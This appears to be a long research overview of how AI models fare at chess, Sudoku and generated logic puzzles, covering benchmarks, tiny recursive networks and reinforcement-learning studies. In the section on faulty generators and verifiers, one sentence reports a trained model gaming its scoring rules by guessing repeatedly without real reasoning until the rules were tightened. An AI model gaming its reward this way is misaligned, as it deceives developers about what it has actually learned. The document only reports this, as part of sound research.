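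OpenAI's rise looks steeper than it was because GPT-5.5's rating was unusually low. GPT-5.1 had reached 1430 in November 2025, and o3 reached 1334 before that. GPT-5.5 was rated between 378 and 523 at every reasoning setting above zero, so more reasoning didn't help it. But on ChessBench, the same model is just 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Lichess list's set-up may have put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, in which case part of the later jump is due to the test.

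The rise in the ratings of Google's models also depended on reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1963 at high effort but only 623 at medium effort. Within three months, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 2037 at medium effort, so good play no longer required the highest setting.

The top rating on the list has barely risen since February 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 2243, only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2178, and because it has played just 13 games, its true rating could be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. The list's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2132 on the FIDE scale. Claude Fable 5.2 has played only 11 games, and GPT-6.2 Astra has no rating there yet. GPT-6 Astra's rating is based on 61 games, of which it won 22 and lost 28.

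How sudden the rise looks also depends on the starting point. The best general model's gain is enormous when measured from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct it is 600 points in a little over three years. A 600-point gap is still large, since the rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 97%, but the rise is much less abrupt than the one in ARC scores.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 puzzles that none of them can have seen. To create the puzzles, a program played the first six moves of each game at random, let Stockfish continue at varying strengths, and picked out positions with a single best move. The random start makes memorised openings useless. In December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. Five people, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried about 20 and solved between 40% and 75%.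 Gemini 3 Pro had been released a month earlier, so even after the jump in game ratings, models still trailed the stronger human players on new positions.

### Is losing track of the board the main problem?

A language model receives a chess position as text, either as a list of moves or as a line of letters and numbers that describes each row of the board. To find a legal move, it has to work out where every piece stands and where each can go, and to plan ahead it has to do the same for positions that haven't occurred yet. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested this skill in *ChessQA* by giving models a position and up to 15 moves and asking for the exact position that results. They found persistent weaknesses on this skill and the four others they tested, which range from recognising tactical patterns to judging which side has the advantage.

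The ChessBench summary argues that language models play weakly mainly because they fail to track the board. It scores "coherence" by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games completed without an illegal one. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest player, scored 0.810. As its main evidence, the summary reports that giving an unspecified Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%.

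That 8% is hard to reconcile with the Lichess Classical list, where every Claude Opus model made a legal first attempt at least 85% of the time, apparently without a list of legal moves. The figure probably reflects one unfavourable set-up. The summary also attributes the flaw to architecture rather than a lack of data. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is strong evidence against this, because it is a general language model from 2023 that hardly ever attempted an illegal move.

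Board tracking explains much of the weakness of the older chat models, which lost many games by making illegal moves. It explains less about reasoning models, some of which track the board well but still choose weak moves. Liu and colleagues found that o3 and DeepSeek R1 could name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves almost perfectly, but neither could beat Maia-1100. On the Lichess list, GPT-5.5 at low effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort had nearly the same rate of legal first attempts, 98.0% and 98.2%, but their ratings were more than 1,300 points apart.

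### What happened when researchers trained models to play

Hwang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The training set had 19,200 puzzle positions, each with a list of legal moves. In one version, the model received a reward only for the best move. The other version used a dense reward of the kind ARC-AGI-3 lacks. DeepMind's chess network scored every move by its chance of winning, so a decent second choice received partial credit.

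The dense reward generally worked better, and with the sparse one two of the models learned nothing useful. Even with the dense reward, the models levelled off at solving 25–30% of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues put human experts' accuracy at 60–80%. The researchers then had two of the models study 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning about chess before the reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller analyses afterwards but solved no more puzzles, and one did worse.

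To find out why, Hwang and colleagues gave the models two simpler tasks before any reinforcement learning. Every model scored 0.0% when asked to write out the position after one to five moves. The best model scored 53.7% at choosing the better of two moves, little better than chance. They concluded that the models knew too little about chess for reinforcement learning to build on, and suggested that it works better for mathematics because pretraining data contain so much of it.

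This is plausible but not proven. One wrong character was presumably enough to fail the first task, so the 0.0% score may understate how much the models had learned. The training set was also tiny compared with the 15 billion scored moves used to train DeepMind's network. Reinforcement learning might have produced better results with a larger model or longer training.

Other experiments suggest that adding chess knowledge helps. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, a language model that reached a rating of 1788 after being fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games, but they warn that such training can damage a model's ordinary writing. Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest models in their tests. They trained it on conversations about chess, then on selected games from ChessArena, and finally with reinforcement learning using rewards from Stockfish. The model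 rose from near the bottom of the ranking to first among models that don't reason before answering, when given the list of legal moves. Its scores in coding, mathematics and logic also improved.

Bhaskar and colleagues connected a Leela chess network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, so that the language model could use the chess network's internal representation of the board. They first trained the connection with questions about where pieces stood, which moves were legal and what the board would look like several moves later. After further training on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the combined model had a rating of 1782. When they replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the rating fell to 514, which they also gave to a model that lost all 32 of its games. Skipping the training on questions had the same effect.

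The team then improved the combined model in seven rounds. In each round, the model explained a position, analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and merged the results into a better explanation. The team used Stockfish to filter out explanations that recommended worse moves, then trained the model on the rest. The model's rating rose to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Results were similar over the first few rounds when the team started instead from explanations based on an older version of Stockfish's scoring, without any text from GPT-5.6 Sol.

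The final model used an existing chess network to process the board, so its results don't show that an ordinary language model could do as well. They do show how much a university group could achieve once it set out to make a language model play chess, a task for which a reliable, easy-to-run verifier had long been available.

### What did AI companies do about chess?

OpenAI added chess games to its pretraining data. Apart from that, the clearest sign of a major developer's interest in chess is Google's support for Game Arena. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presented the platform as a new kind of benchmark and said that permanent rankings would follow the opening tournament. An announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that current models played games "not very well atm". Three months later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to overtake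 GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on the Lichess list.

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in chess, well ahead of the previous generation. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, attributed their play to pattern recognition and strategic reasoning and didn't mention any training on chess. The timing is consistent with targeted training, but three months is a short time to change a major model. Gemini 3 Pro also did far better on ARC-AGI-2 than earlier models, so a general improvement in reasoning could have raised both scores.

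However, general reasoning ability can't easily explain how the models rank at chess. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than earlier models, but on the Lichess list it rates 182 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out seven months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so Astra may be as good at chess. But if chess strength followed general reasoning ability, Astra should be well ahead.

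## How did language models fare on Sudoku and its variants?

Answers are much easier to check in Sudoku than in chess, but general language models still did badly at Sudoku long after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had begun to work. In March 2026, the best of 51 models solved only five of the 15 Sudokus in one test.

AI systems can approach Sudoku in three ways. A language model can reason in words from cell to cell until the grid is full. It can also write a program, or state the rules for an existing solver, and let the software search for the solution. Or a researcher can train a small neural network only on Sudokus. In 2025, language models working in words solved hardly any full-size puzzles. Using a solver raised one model's score on a set of Sudoku variants from about 10% to 75%. Networks with a few million weights learned to solve most of a collection of very hard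 ordinary Sudokus.

### Why test language models without tools?

Computers could solve ordinary Sudokus long before chatbots existed. A backtracking program puts the lowest allowed digit in the first empty cell and moves on to the next. When a cell has no allowed digit left, the program goes back and changes an earlier digit. A chatbot that can run code can use such a program, so its failure to solve a Sudoku in words has little practical importance.

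Testers don't let models use tools because they want to know whether a model can keep a long series of deductions consistent by itself. Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese company that released a Sudoku test for language models, found that models often placed digits that each looked fine and then ran into a contradiction near the end. Some then gave an almost correct grid, and others told the user that the puzzle couldn't be solved.

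Models had these problems even on ordinary Sudokus. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of 1,000 9×9 puzzles. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, solved none of the ten they tried. Ten puzzles is a very small sample, and the prompt banned code and backtracking, so the reasoning models weren't allowed to use trial and error even in their chains of thought.

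### Sudoku-Bench and its unfamiliar rules

Sakana AI's test, Sudoku-Bench (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025), has 100 puzzles, with 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Twenty are difficult ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, the Japanese publisher that gave Sudoku its name. The rest are variants, many with rules that a solver is unlikely to have seen before. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about solving such puzzles, chose 50 of the 9×9 puzzles.

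Many variants start with few digits or none, so the solver first has to find a "break-in", a deduction from the way the rules interact. In a 6×6 puzzle called *Sumthings*, a line passes through several regions, and its digits must have the same sum in each. One line covers two cells in one region and four in another. Two different digits from 1 to 6 add up to at most 5 + 6 = 11, and four different digits add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so the sum must be 10 or 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out, applied the same reasoning to a second line, and ruled out two of the four combinations. The other two left so few possibilities that it could find the solution by trial and error.

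When models had to give the whole solution in one reply, the best of them, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, solved 14 of 100 puzzles: eleven 4×4, one 6×6 and two 9×9. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11, none of them 9×9.

In a second setting, the model placed at least one digit per turn and then saw the updated grid. The test ended at the first wrong digit. No model solved a 6×6 puzzle this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of 1.8 correct digits on the 9×9 grids before its first mistake. Seely and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness was finding the break-in. In a puzzle called *Ascension*, an expert found it in about four and a half minutes. Gemini understood the rules but soon started guessing, and no model made progress.

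The most common failure was a confident but wrong solution. Some models also wrongly claimed that the puzzle didn't give enough information to solve it. They may have been misled by their familiarity with ordinary Sudoku, where a 9×9 puzzle needs at least 17 starting digits, while many variants have none.

Sakana AI also released training material for these puzzles, including transcripts of more than 2,000 hours of expert solving, or about 10 million words. The company argued that written examples of good step-by-step reasoning are rare online. From 2025, developers who wanted to improve a model's Sudoku solving had both a verifier and a large set of worked examples.

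### How Sudoku compares with lesser-known puzzles

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) allows a comparison between Sudoku and similar puzzles with less training data. It tested models on 300 logic puzzles from a Japanese puzzle community, 15 of each of 20 types. A program can check even a partial solution to any type against its rules. Members of the community consider it bad manners to post solutions, so few of the answers are likely to be in training data.

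Sudoku tied for eleventh place among the 20 types. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 Sudokus but all 15 norinori puzzles, in which the solver shades pairs of neighbouring cells so that each region contains exactly two shaded cells. It also solved 13 of the 15 shikaku puzzles, which require dividing a grid into rectangles of given sizes. Waugh describes Sudoku as one of the most common types in training data. If the amount of data had determined the order, Sudoku should have been near the top.

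However, the puzzle types also differ in difficulty, and one puzzle more or less changes a model's score on a type by 6.7 points. Waugh found that models did better on puzzles solved by repetitive moves. How well a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 38.5% of the variation in success rates, while the number of moves explained 9.2%. This may put Sudoku at a disadvantage, since the digits in its solution keep changing from cell to cell. The comparison is still evidence that a lot of general material about a puzzle doesn't make a model good at solving it.

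Models solved many more puzzles with more reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 solved one of the 300 puzzles in a single reply. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 81, even though 35% of its requests failed before it could answer, apparently because of a time limit. Models released before late 2024, when reasoning models first appeared, solved almost none.

Models also did better when they could use the checking program during the attempt. They could make a move, learn which rule it broke and where, and try again. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways, its success rate rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. Consulting a good verifier while solving can therefore raise a model's score without further training.

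These results are from March 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Given those models' ARC scores, GPT-5.2's results probably understate what the best models can do now. However, Astra's chess rating shows that a high ARC score doesn't guarantee a similar gain on other tasks.

### What happens when a solver does the searching?

To solve a Sudoku variant, a model has to understand the rules and then search for a grid that satisfies them. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) separated these steps by giving models the Sudoku-Bench puzzles with and without a logic solver, a program that searches for solutions that meet a list of conditions.

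The models wrote the conditions in Answer Set Programming (ASP), a language for specifying what must be true of a solution but not how to find it. For an ordinary Sudoku, the program requires one digit in each cell and no repeated digits in any row, column or box. A variant needs further statements for its extra rules. After the solver ran the program and returned the result, the model accepted the solution or revised the program. The prompt included a short guide to ASP but no advice about Sudoku.

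| Model | Alone | With solver, no revisions | With solver and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.3% | 33.0% | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 15.0% | 17.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 38.0% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (not a reasoning model) | 1.0% | 9.0% | 21.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently understood the rules of about three-quarters of the puzzles well enough to state them exactly. It had failed most of those puzzles on its own because it couldn't carry out the search in words. The remaining errors support this reading. With revisions, the four reasoning models still failed 122 times in total. In 106 of these failures, the program ran but misstated the puzzle, so the solver returned a wrong grid or found that no grid fitted. Eleven programs had syntax errors, and only five ran out of time.

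The same split appeared in logic grid puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the largest grids that Ishay and Lee tested (12 by 12) on its own and all of them with the solver. It wrote about the same amount of text in both cases.

A solver doesn't need the break-in that a human expert looks for, so the 74.7% score isn't progress on the skill that Sudoku-Bench was designed to measure. Seely and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that software could easily solve many of their puzzles, including *Ascension*. The higher score is more relevant, though, for predicting what AI systems can do in practice. It also suggests that developer attention has indirect effects, because the programming skill that developers had trained for commercial reasons also made models much better at puzzles with no commercial demand.

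### Small networks that learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network built for puzzles (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). HRM has 27 million weights and was not trained on text. It takes in a whole puzzle and produces a whole answer, with no written reasoning in between.

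HRM has two parts that update at different speeds. The fast part updates its internal state several times while the slow part stays fixed. The slow part then updates once, using the fast part's result, and gives the fast part a new starting point. After a few cycles, the network produces a full grid. It can then begin another round from its current state to improve the answer, up to 16 times.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 puzzles from a collection they called Sudoku-Extreme. A good conventional solver has to take back an average of 22 guesses per puzzle in this collection, compared with 0.45 in Sudoku-Bench. HRM solved 55% of about 423,000 test puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size, with the same training, solved none. The paper's summary mentions nearly perfect Sudoku results alongside the figure of 1,000 training examples, but the version that achieved them was trained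 on 3.8 million puzzles.

Training programs can also generate many Sudokus from a small set. A valid grid stays valid if every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 becomes a 3. Relabelling the digits in every possible way gives 9! = 362,880 versions of each puzzle, and swapping rows or columns within the same band of boxes gives many more. The same changes turn the original solution into the solution of the new puzzle, so the new puzzle doesn't have to be solved separately.

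Four months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has a single network with only two layers, which works as follows:

1. The network receives the puzzle, a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. It updates the scratch paper six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous scratch paper.
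3. It updates the answer once, using the scratch paper.
4. It carries out steps 2 and 3 three times, which completes one round.
5. During training, a program compares the answer with the correct grid after each round and adjusts the weights. The next round continues from the current answer and scratch paper, for up to 16 rounds.

A full attempt therefore runs the same two layers 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 times. The network can change any cell in any round, while a language model that writes out a grid digit by digit can't erase a digit it has already written. TRM trained on 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 shuffled versions of each, generally in less than 36 hours on one graphics card.

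| Network | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million for Sudoku, 19 million otherwise | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Each network in the table was trained separately on each kind of puzzle, and the ARC scores are for the public evaluation puzzles. TRM's best-known Sudoku score, 87.4%, came from a version without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of its input. That version solved no mazes. Adding layers worsened the Sudoku results, because a larger network tends to memorise its examples when there are so few.

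Many of the remaining failures occurred because the models got stuck on wrong solutions. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, even if that state is a wrong solution. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, found that TRM gets stuck in a similar way. They ran 100 attempts in parallel with a little random noise and kept the answer that the network rated most likely to be correct. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, eight of the 100 attempts got unstuck. The method raised the score on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.28% to 98.75% without any new training.

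Sghaier and colleagues also trained a TRM on six types of puzzle from Waugh's collection and compared it with language models on five of them, including Sudoku. With the noise, TRM solved 91.2% of the test puzzles. The best language model solved 34.7% in a single reply, and seven leading models together solved 55.1%, counting every puzzle that any of them solved by any method. The test was small (the percentages imply 49 puzzles). TRM was also trained on thousands of puzzles of these types, and nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the language models were trained on any.

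### Did the results hold up?

Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), tested the published version of HRM on Sudoku-Extreme and measured 55.08%, almost exactly the figure originally reported. The model also solved 98 of 100 handmade Nikoli Sudokus that were not in its training data. It needed an average of 3.3 rounds for these, compared with 5.6 for the puzzles it solved in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. Evidently, puzzles that require ingenuity from people can be easy for a network that has learned to search.

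Karasawa and Ichikawa also report that Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 0% and 4% of the Nikoli puzzles. This comparison is weaker because they limited most replies to 8,192 tokens, which is very little for a long chain of thought. But when they removed the limit for Gemini's single replies, its score rose only from 0% to 2%.

The ARC results held up less well on semi-private puzzles. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. For TRM, ARC Prize measured 40% and 6.2%. In the HRM tests, the two-speed design mattered little. An ordinary transformer using the same loop of repeated improvement came within about five points of HRM. The loop mattered much more, since going from one round to eight doubled the score.

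HRM also relied on training with the worked examples from the test puzzles, though its training data didn't include the answers it would have to give. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score on the public puzzles fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training and doesn't receive the examples as input when it answers, so it can't attempt a puzzle without a label. TRM has the same limitation. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero.

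### What can a Sudoku network show about general models?

A small amount of work aimed at Sudoku produced better results than general models had. In October 2025, one researcher's network solved most of a set of very hard Sudokus after a day or so of training. Five months later, GPT-5.2 still solved only five of Waugh's 15 Sudokus. On the same 15, Sghaier and colleagues' network solved 46.7% without the noise and 97.8% with it.

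Critics object that results from a network built for one type of puzzle are weak evidence about general-purpose models. galen, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote that looping networks like HRM should be expected to do well on mazes and Sudoku, and that a poor choice of comparison had made HRM's improvement look larger. The networks' limitations support the objection. A Sudoku network can't read rules, so it couldn't attempt most of Sudoku-Bench, while a language model can at least work out what a new puzzle requires. Ordinary programs could also already solve Sudoku perfectly, so the networks added nothing to what computers could do.

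The objection is a good answer to the claim that tiny networks reason better than large models. But HRM and TRM still learned ordinary Sudoku with little data and modest computing power, so defenders of verifier's law can't explain the slow progress on it by saying that neural networks couldn't yet learn the puzzle.

The reasoning model's poor results may have had more to do with a lack of practice than with its design. The ordinary transformer solved only 16.9% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles even after training on 3.8 million examples, which gives some support to the argument that language models learn differently and might need far more practice. But that transformer had to produce the whole grid at once, while a reasoning model can work through a chain of thought and correct itself.

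## What happens when models are trained on generated puzzles?

Language models may have done badly at Sudoku only because they lacked practice. Researchers can test this with generated puzzles, which provide unlimited practice. They take a model that fails at a set of puzzles, train it on them with reinforcement learning, and test it again. In three studies from 2025, models that had solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles solved between 44% and 89% after training. They also did better on puzzles they hadn't practised, but the effect on their performance in mathematics ranged from none to large.

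These studies used the same verifier before and after training, and the main change was that someone decided to train on the puzzles. They are therefore the closest thing to an experiment that adds developer attention while keeping ease of verification fixed. But the generator also supplies training data, so attention and data coverage increase together, and the studies can't separate their effects.

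### How a puzzle generator works

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, give an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A program could produce this puzzle and mark the answers as follows:

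1. The program picks a hidden solution at random: Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.
2. It builds a statement for each person from templates, keeping only true statements for knights and false ones for knaves. The hidden solution is then certain to fit the clues.
3. It tries every other combination of knights and knaves. If another one fits too, it writes new statements.
4. It makes later puzzles harder by adding people or complicating the statements. The puzzles in *Logic-RL* have two to eight people.
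5. When a model answers, the program compares the answer with the hidden solution.

With two people, the third step covers only four combinations:

| Zoey | Oliver | Does it fit the clues? |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | No, because Zoey's statement would be false |
| Knight | Knave | No, because Oliver's statement would be true |
| Knave | Knight | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | No, because Zoey's statement would be true |

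Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which a computer still checks almost instantly.

Some generators can create a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) produces Sudokus by erasing cells from a complete grid. Its verifier checks answers against the rules, so it can accept any valid solution if a puzzle has several. For integration problems, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate.

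Generators and verifiers can also contain mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repairs to Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle types. For two types, the verifier had rejected valid solutions that differed from the stored one, and the crosswords contained made-up filler letters. Xie and colleagues' model exploited early versions of their scoring rules, for example by guessing repeatedly without real reasoning, until they tightened the rules.

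Good puzzle generators take skilled work, but they are cheap by the standards of AI training. For RLVE, Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand because language models had trouble writing clear instructions and reliable checks. They still considered this much cheaper than building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that cost roughly $138,000 and took 127,000 hours of processor time. AI agents have since taken over some of the work. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* describes agents that expanded 400 families of puzzles into 953, while other agents filtered out faulty puzzles by trying to solve them with code.

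### How much did the models improve at puzzles?

Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles. Its success rate rose from 19% to 89%, higher than OpenAI's o1 (42%) and DeepSeek R1 (81%) and close to o3-mini (94%). The training puzzles had three to seven people, but the model also improved from 1% to 67% on puzzles with eight, so it had evidently learned a method and not just a set of answers.

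Other teams trained models on many kinds of puzzle at once. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used 35 tasks, including Sudoku and ciphers. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used the 36 types mentioned above, along with ARC puzzles and mathematics problems. Both teams also tested their models on KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles that require little outside knowledge, and on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

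| Study | Starting model | Practised puzzles | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 2.8% → 44.4% | 11.6% → 48.1% | 0.3% → 10.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 1.6% → 52.9% | 10.9% → 62.2% | 4.5% → 19.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 12.6% → 62.6% | 54.7% → 65.0% | 16.6% → 60.6% |

The KOR-Bench gains in the first two rows are inflated because those models started as base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions, without any of this puzzle training, scored 38.6% and 54.7%. The puzzle-trained models scored about 10 and 8 points higher than these, similar to the 10-point gain in the third row.

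Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the Enigmata model to imitate correct solutions written by DeepSeek R1, which raised its score on the puzzles it practised from 12.6% to 46.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 62.6%, well above R1's 49.2%.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice on one kind of task helps with another. Their library has over 100 task generators, for areas from algebra to games. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on one category at a time and tested it on tasks it hadn't practised. Within the same category, scores rose by 2 to 12 points. The model started lowest in games, where its score rose from 0% to 3.3%, or fewer than two of the 50 test problems.

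Some gains across categories were larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 24% to 53%, and training on games raised it to 46%. But training on games lowered the score on ARC-style puzzles from 6.5% to 4.3%, and training on logic slightly lowered the score on games. Some of the gains may come from better formatting, since Stojanovski and colleagues gave a small reward for properly formatted answers, and the model quickly learned to produce them.

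Variety seems to matter more than the number of puzzles. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the RLVE environments and tested them on 50 others. Each larger collection produced better results on the unseen environments, even though a single environment can generate endless puzzles.

### Does puzzle practice improve mathematics?

Xie and colleagues report that their model improved by 125% on AIME problems and by 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. These are relative gains, so the absolute change can be small. For example, a model that goes from 4% to 9% has improved by 125%.

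The SynLogic models did much better at mathematics than their base models, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one on KOR-Bench. On MATH 500, also a set of competition problems, the puzzle-trained 32B model scored 82.0% and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.2%. The two tied at 57.5% on the AMC, and the puzzle-trained model led only on AIME, by 19.6% to 10.0%. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, so puzzles alone were a poor way to learn competition mathematics.

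The largest gain on AIME, Enigmata's rise from 16.6% to 60.6%, came from mathematics training. The model had already reached 62.0% after the imitation stage, in which half the examples were mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the puzzles had improved this model's mathematics. They then added 20,000 puzzles to the training data of a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking from the Chinese company ByteDance, and compared it with the same model trained without them. The model trained with the puzzles scored only 0.4 to 1.9 points higher on three mathematics tests and 0.8 points higher on a science test, an improvement they called a "free lunch".

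Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). They criticised the earlier studies for mixing mathematics into the training or testing only one answer per problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics, then gave it 32 tries at each of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 36%. Imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions accounted for 7 percentage points of the rise, and reinforcement learning with an extra reward for unusual correct solutions accounted for the other 13. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have added only 6.

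RLVE also improved models on ordinary tests. Zeng and colleagues started with a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of processor time on other problems. Training on their 400 environments raised its average on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the original training instead raised it by only 0.5 points, despite running for over three times as long. However, the environments include mathematical operations and tasks from programming contests, so the gains may not come from puzzles alone.

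Training on puzzles can improve a model's mathematics, but far less than it improves its puzzle-solving. The effect also depends on the model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated mathematics tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH test and Meta's Llama model gained 1.1.

### Why training can stall and then take off

A common training method has the model attempt each puzzle several times and compares the attempts with one another. If a group has *n* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score for attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

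*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

This score is called the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If one of 16 attempts is correct, the average is 1/16, so the correct attempt gets +15/16 and each wrong attempt gets −1/16. If all 16 fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

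A group of *n* attempts is useful to a struggling model only if at least one succeeds. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Groups of 16 are common. SynLogic used them, and so did NVIDIA for part of the training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
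|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of the groups are wasted. But if a few lucky successes raise the rate to 1%, useful groups become about nine times as common. The model then learns faster, which makes useful groups more common still. The score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, without any change in the puzzles or the verifier.

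*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with tiny models and simple text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a locked chest, but the player should switch to a hammer after the key has failed a few times. The researchers trained each model from scratch on games they generated, so they could control how often it saw a player switch in time.

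Most training runs either succeeded or failed completely. In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle. In 138 it learned to switch for none, and in 19 for some. When the models had rarely seen the switch, training made them even less likely to try it, because they kept earning rewards with the key.

The researchers could estimate a run's chance of taking off before it began. They used the untrained model's success rate to calculate how many groups would contain a successful switch. One run in ten took off with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. The exact numbers probably don't apply to large language models, since the biggest model in the study had only 85 million weights and the thresholds varied with the training method.

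This result suggests how to define "possible to solve", a condition that verifier's law leaves undefined. For reinforcement learning, a reasonable test is whether the current model succeeds often enough, within the available training budget, to learn from its successes. A puzzle with a perfect verifier can fail this test for years, then pass it soon after a better base model arrives or the training budget increases.

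### Ways to get past the stall

More training is the simplest remedy. In the chest puzzles, all 90 runs failed when the correct switch was very rare. At a level of rarity where every run had failed, 15 of 20 succeeded with four to eight times as much training.

Easier puzzles can also provide the early successes. In RLVE, each environment starts at its lowest difficulty and moves up a level when the model gets at least 90% right at the current one. With only easy puzzles, the model soon succeeded every time and stopped learning, since a group where every attempt succeeds also has advantages of zero. It wasted many attempts when trained on a fixed mixture of easy and very hard puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar benefit from starting with three-letter words when training a model to spell words backwards.

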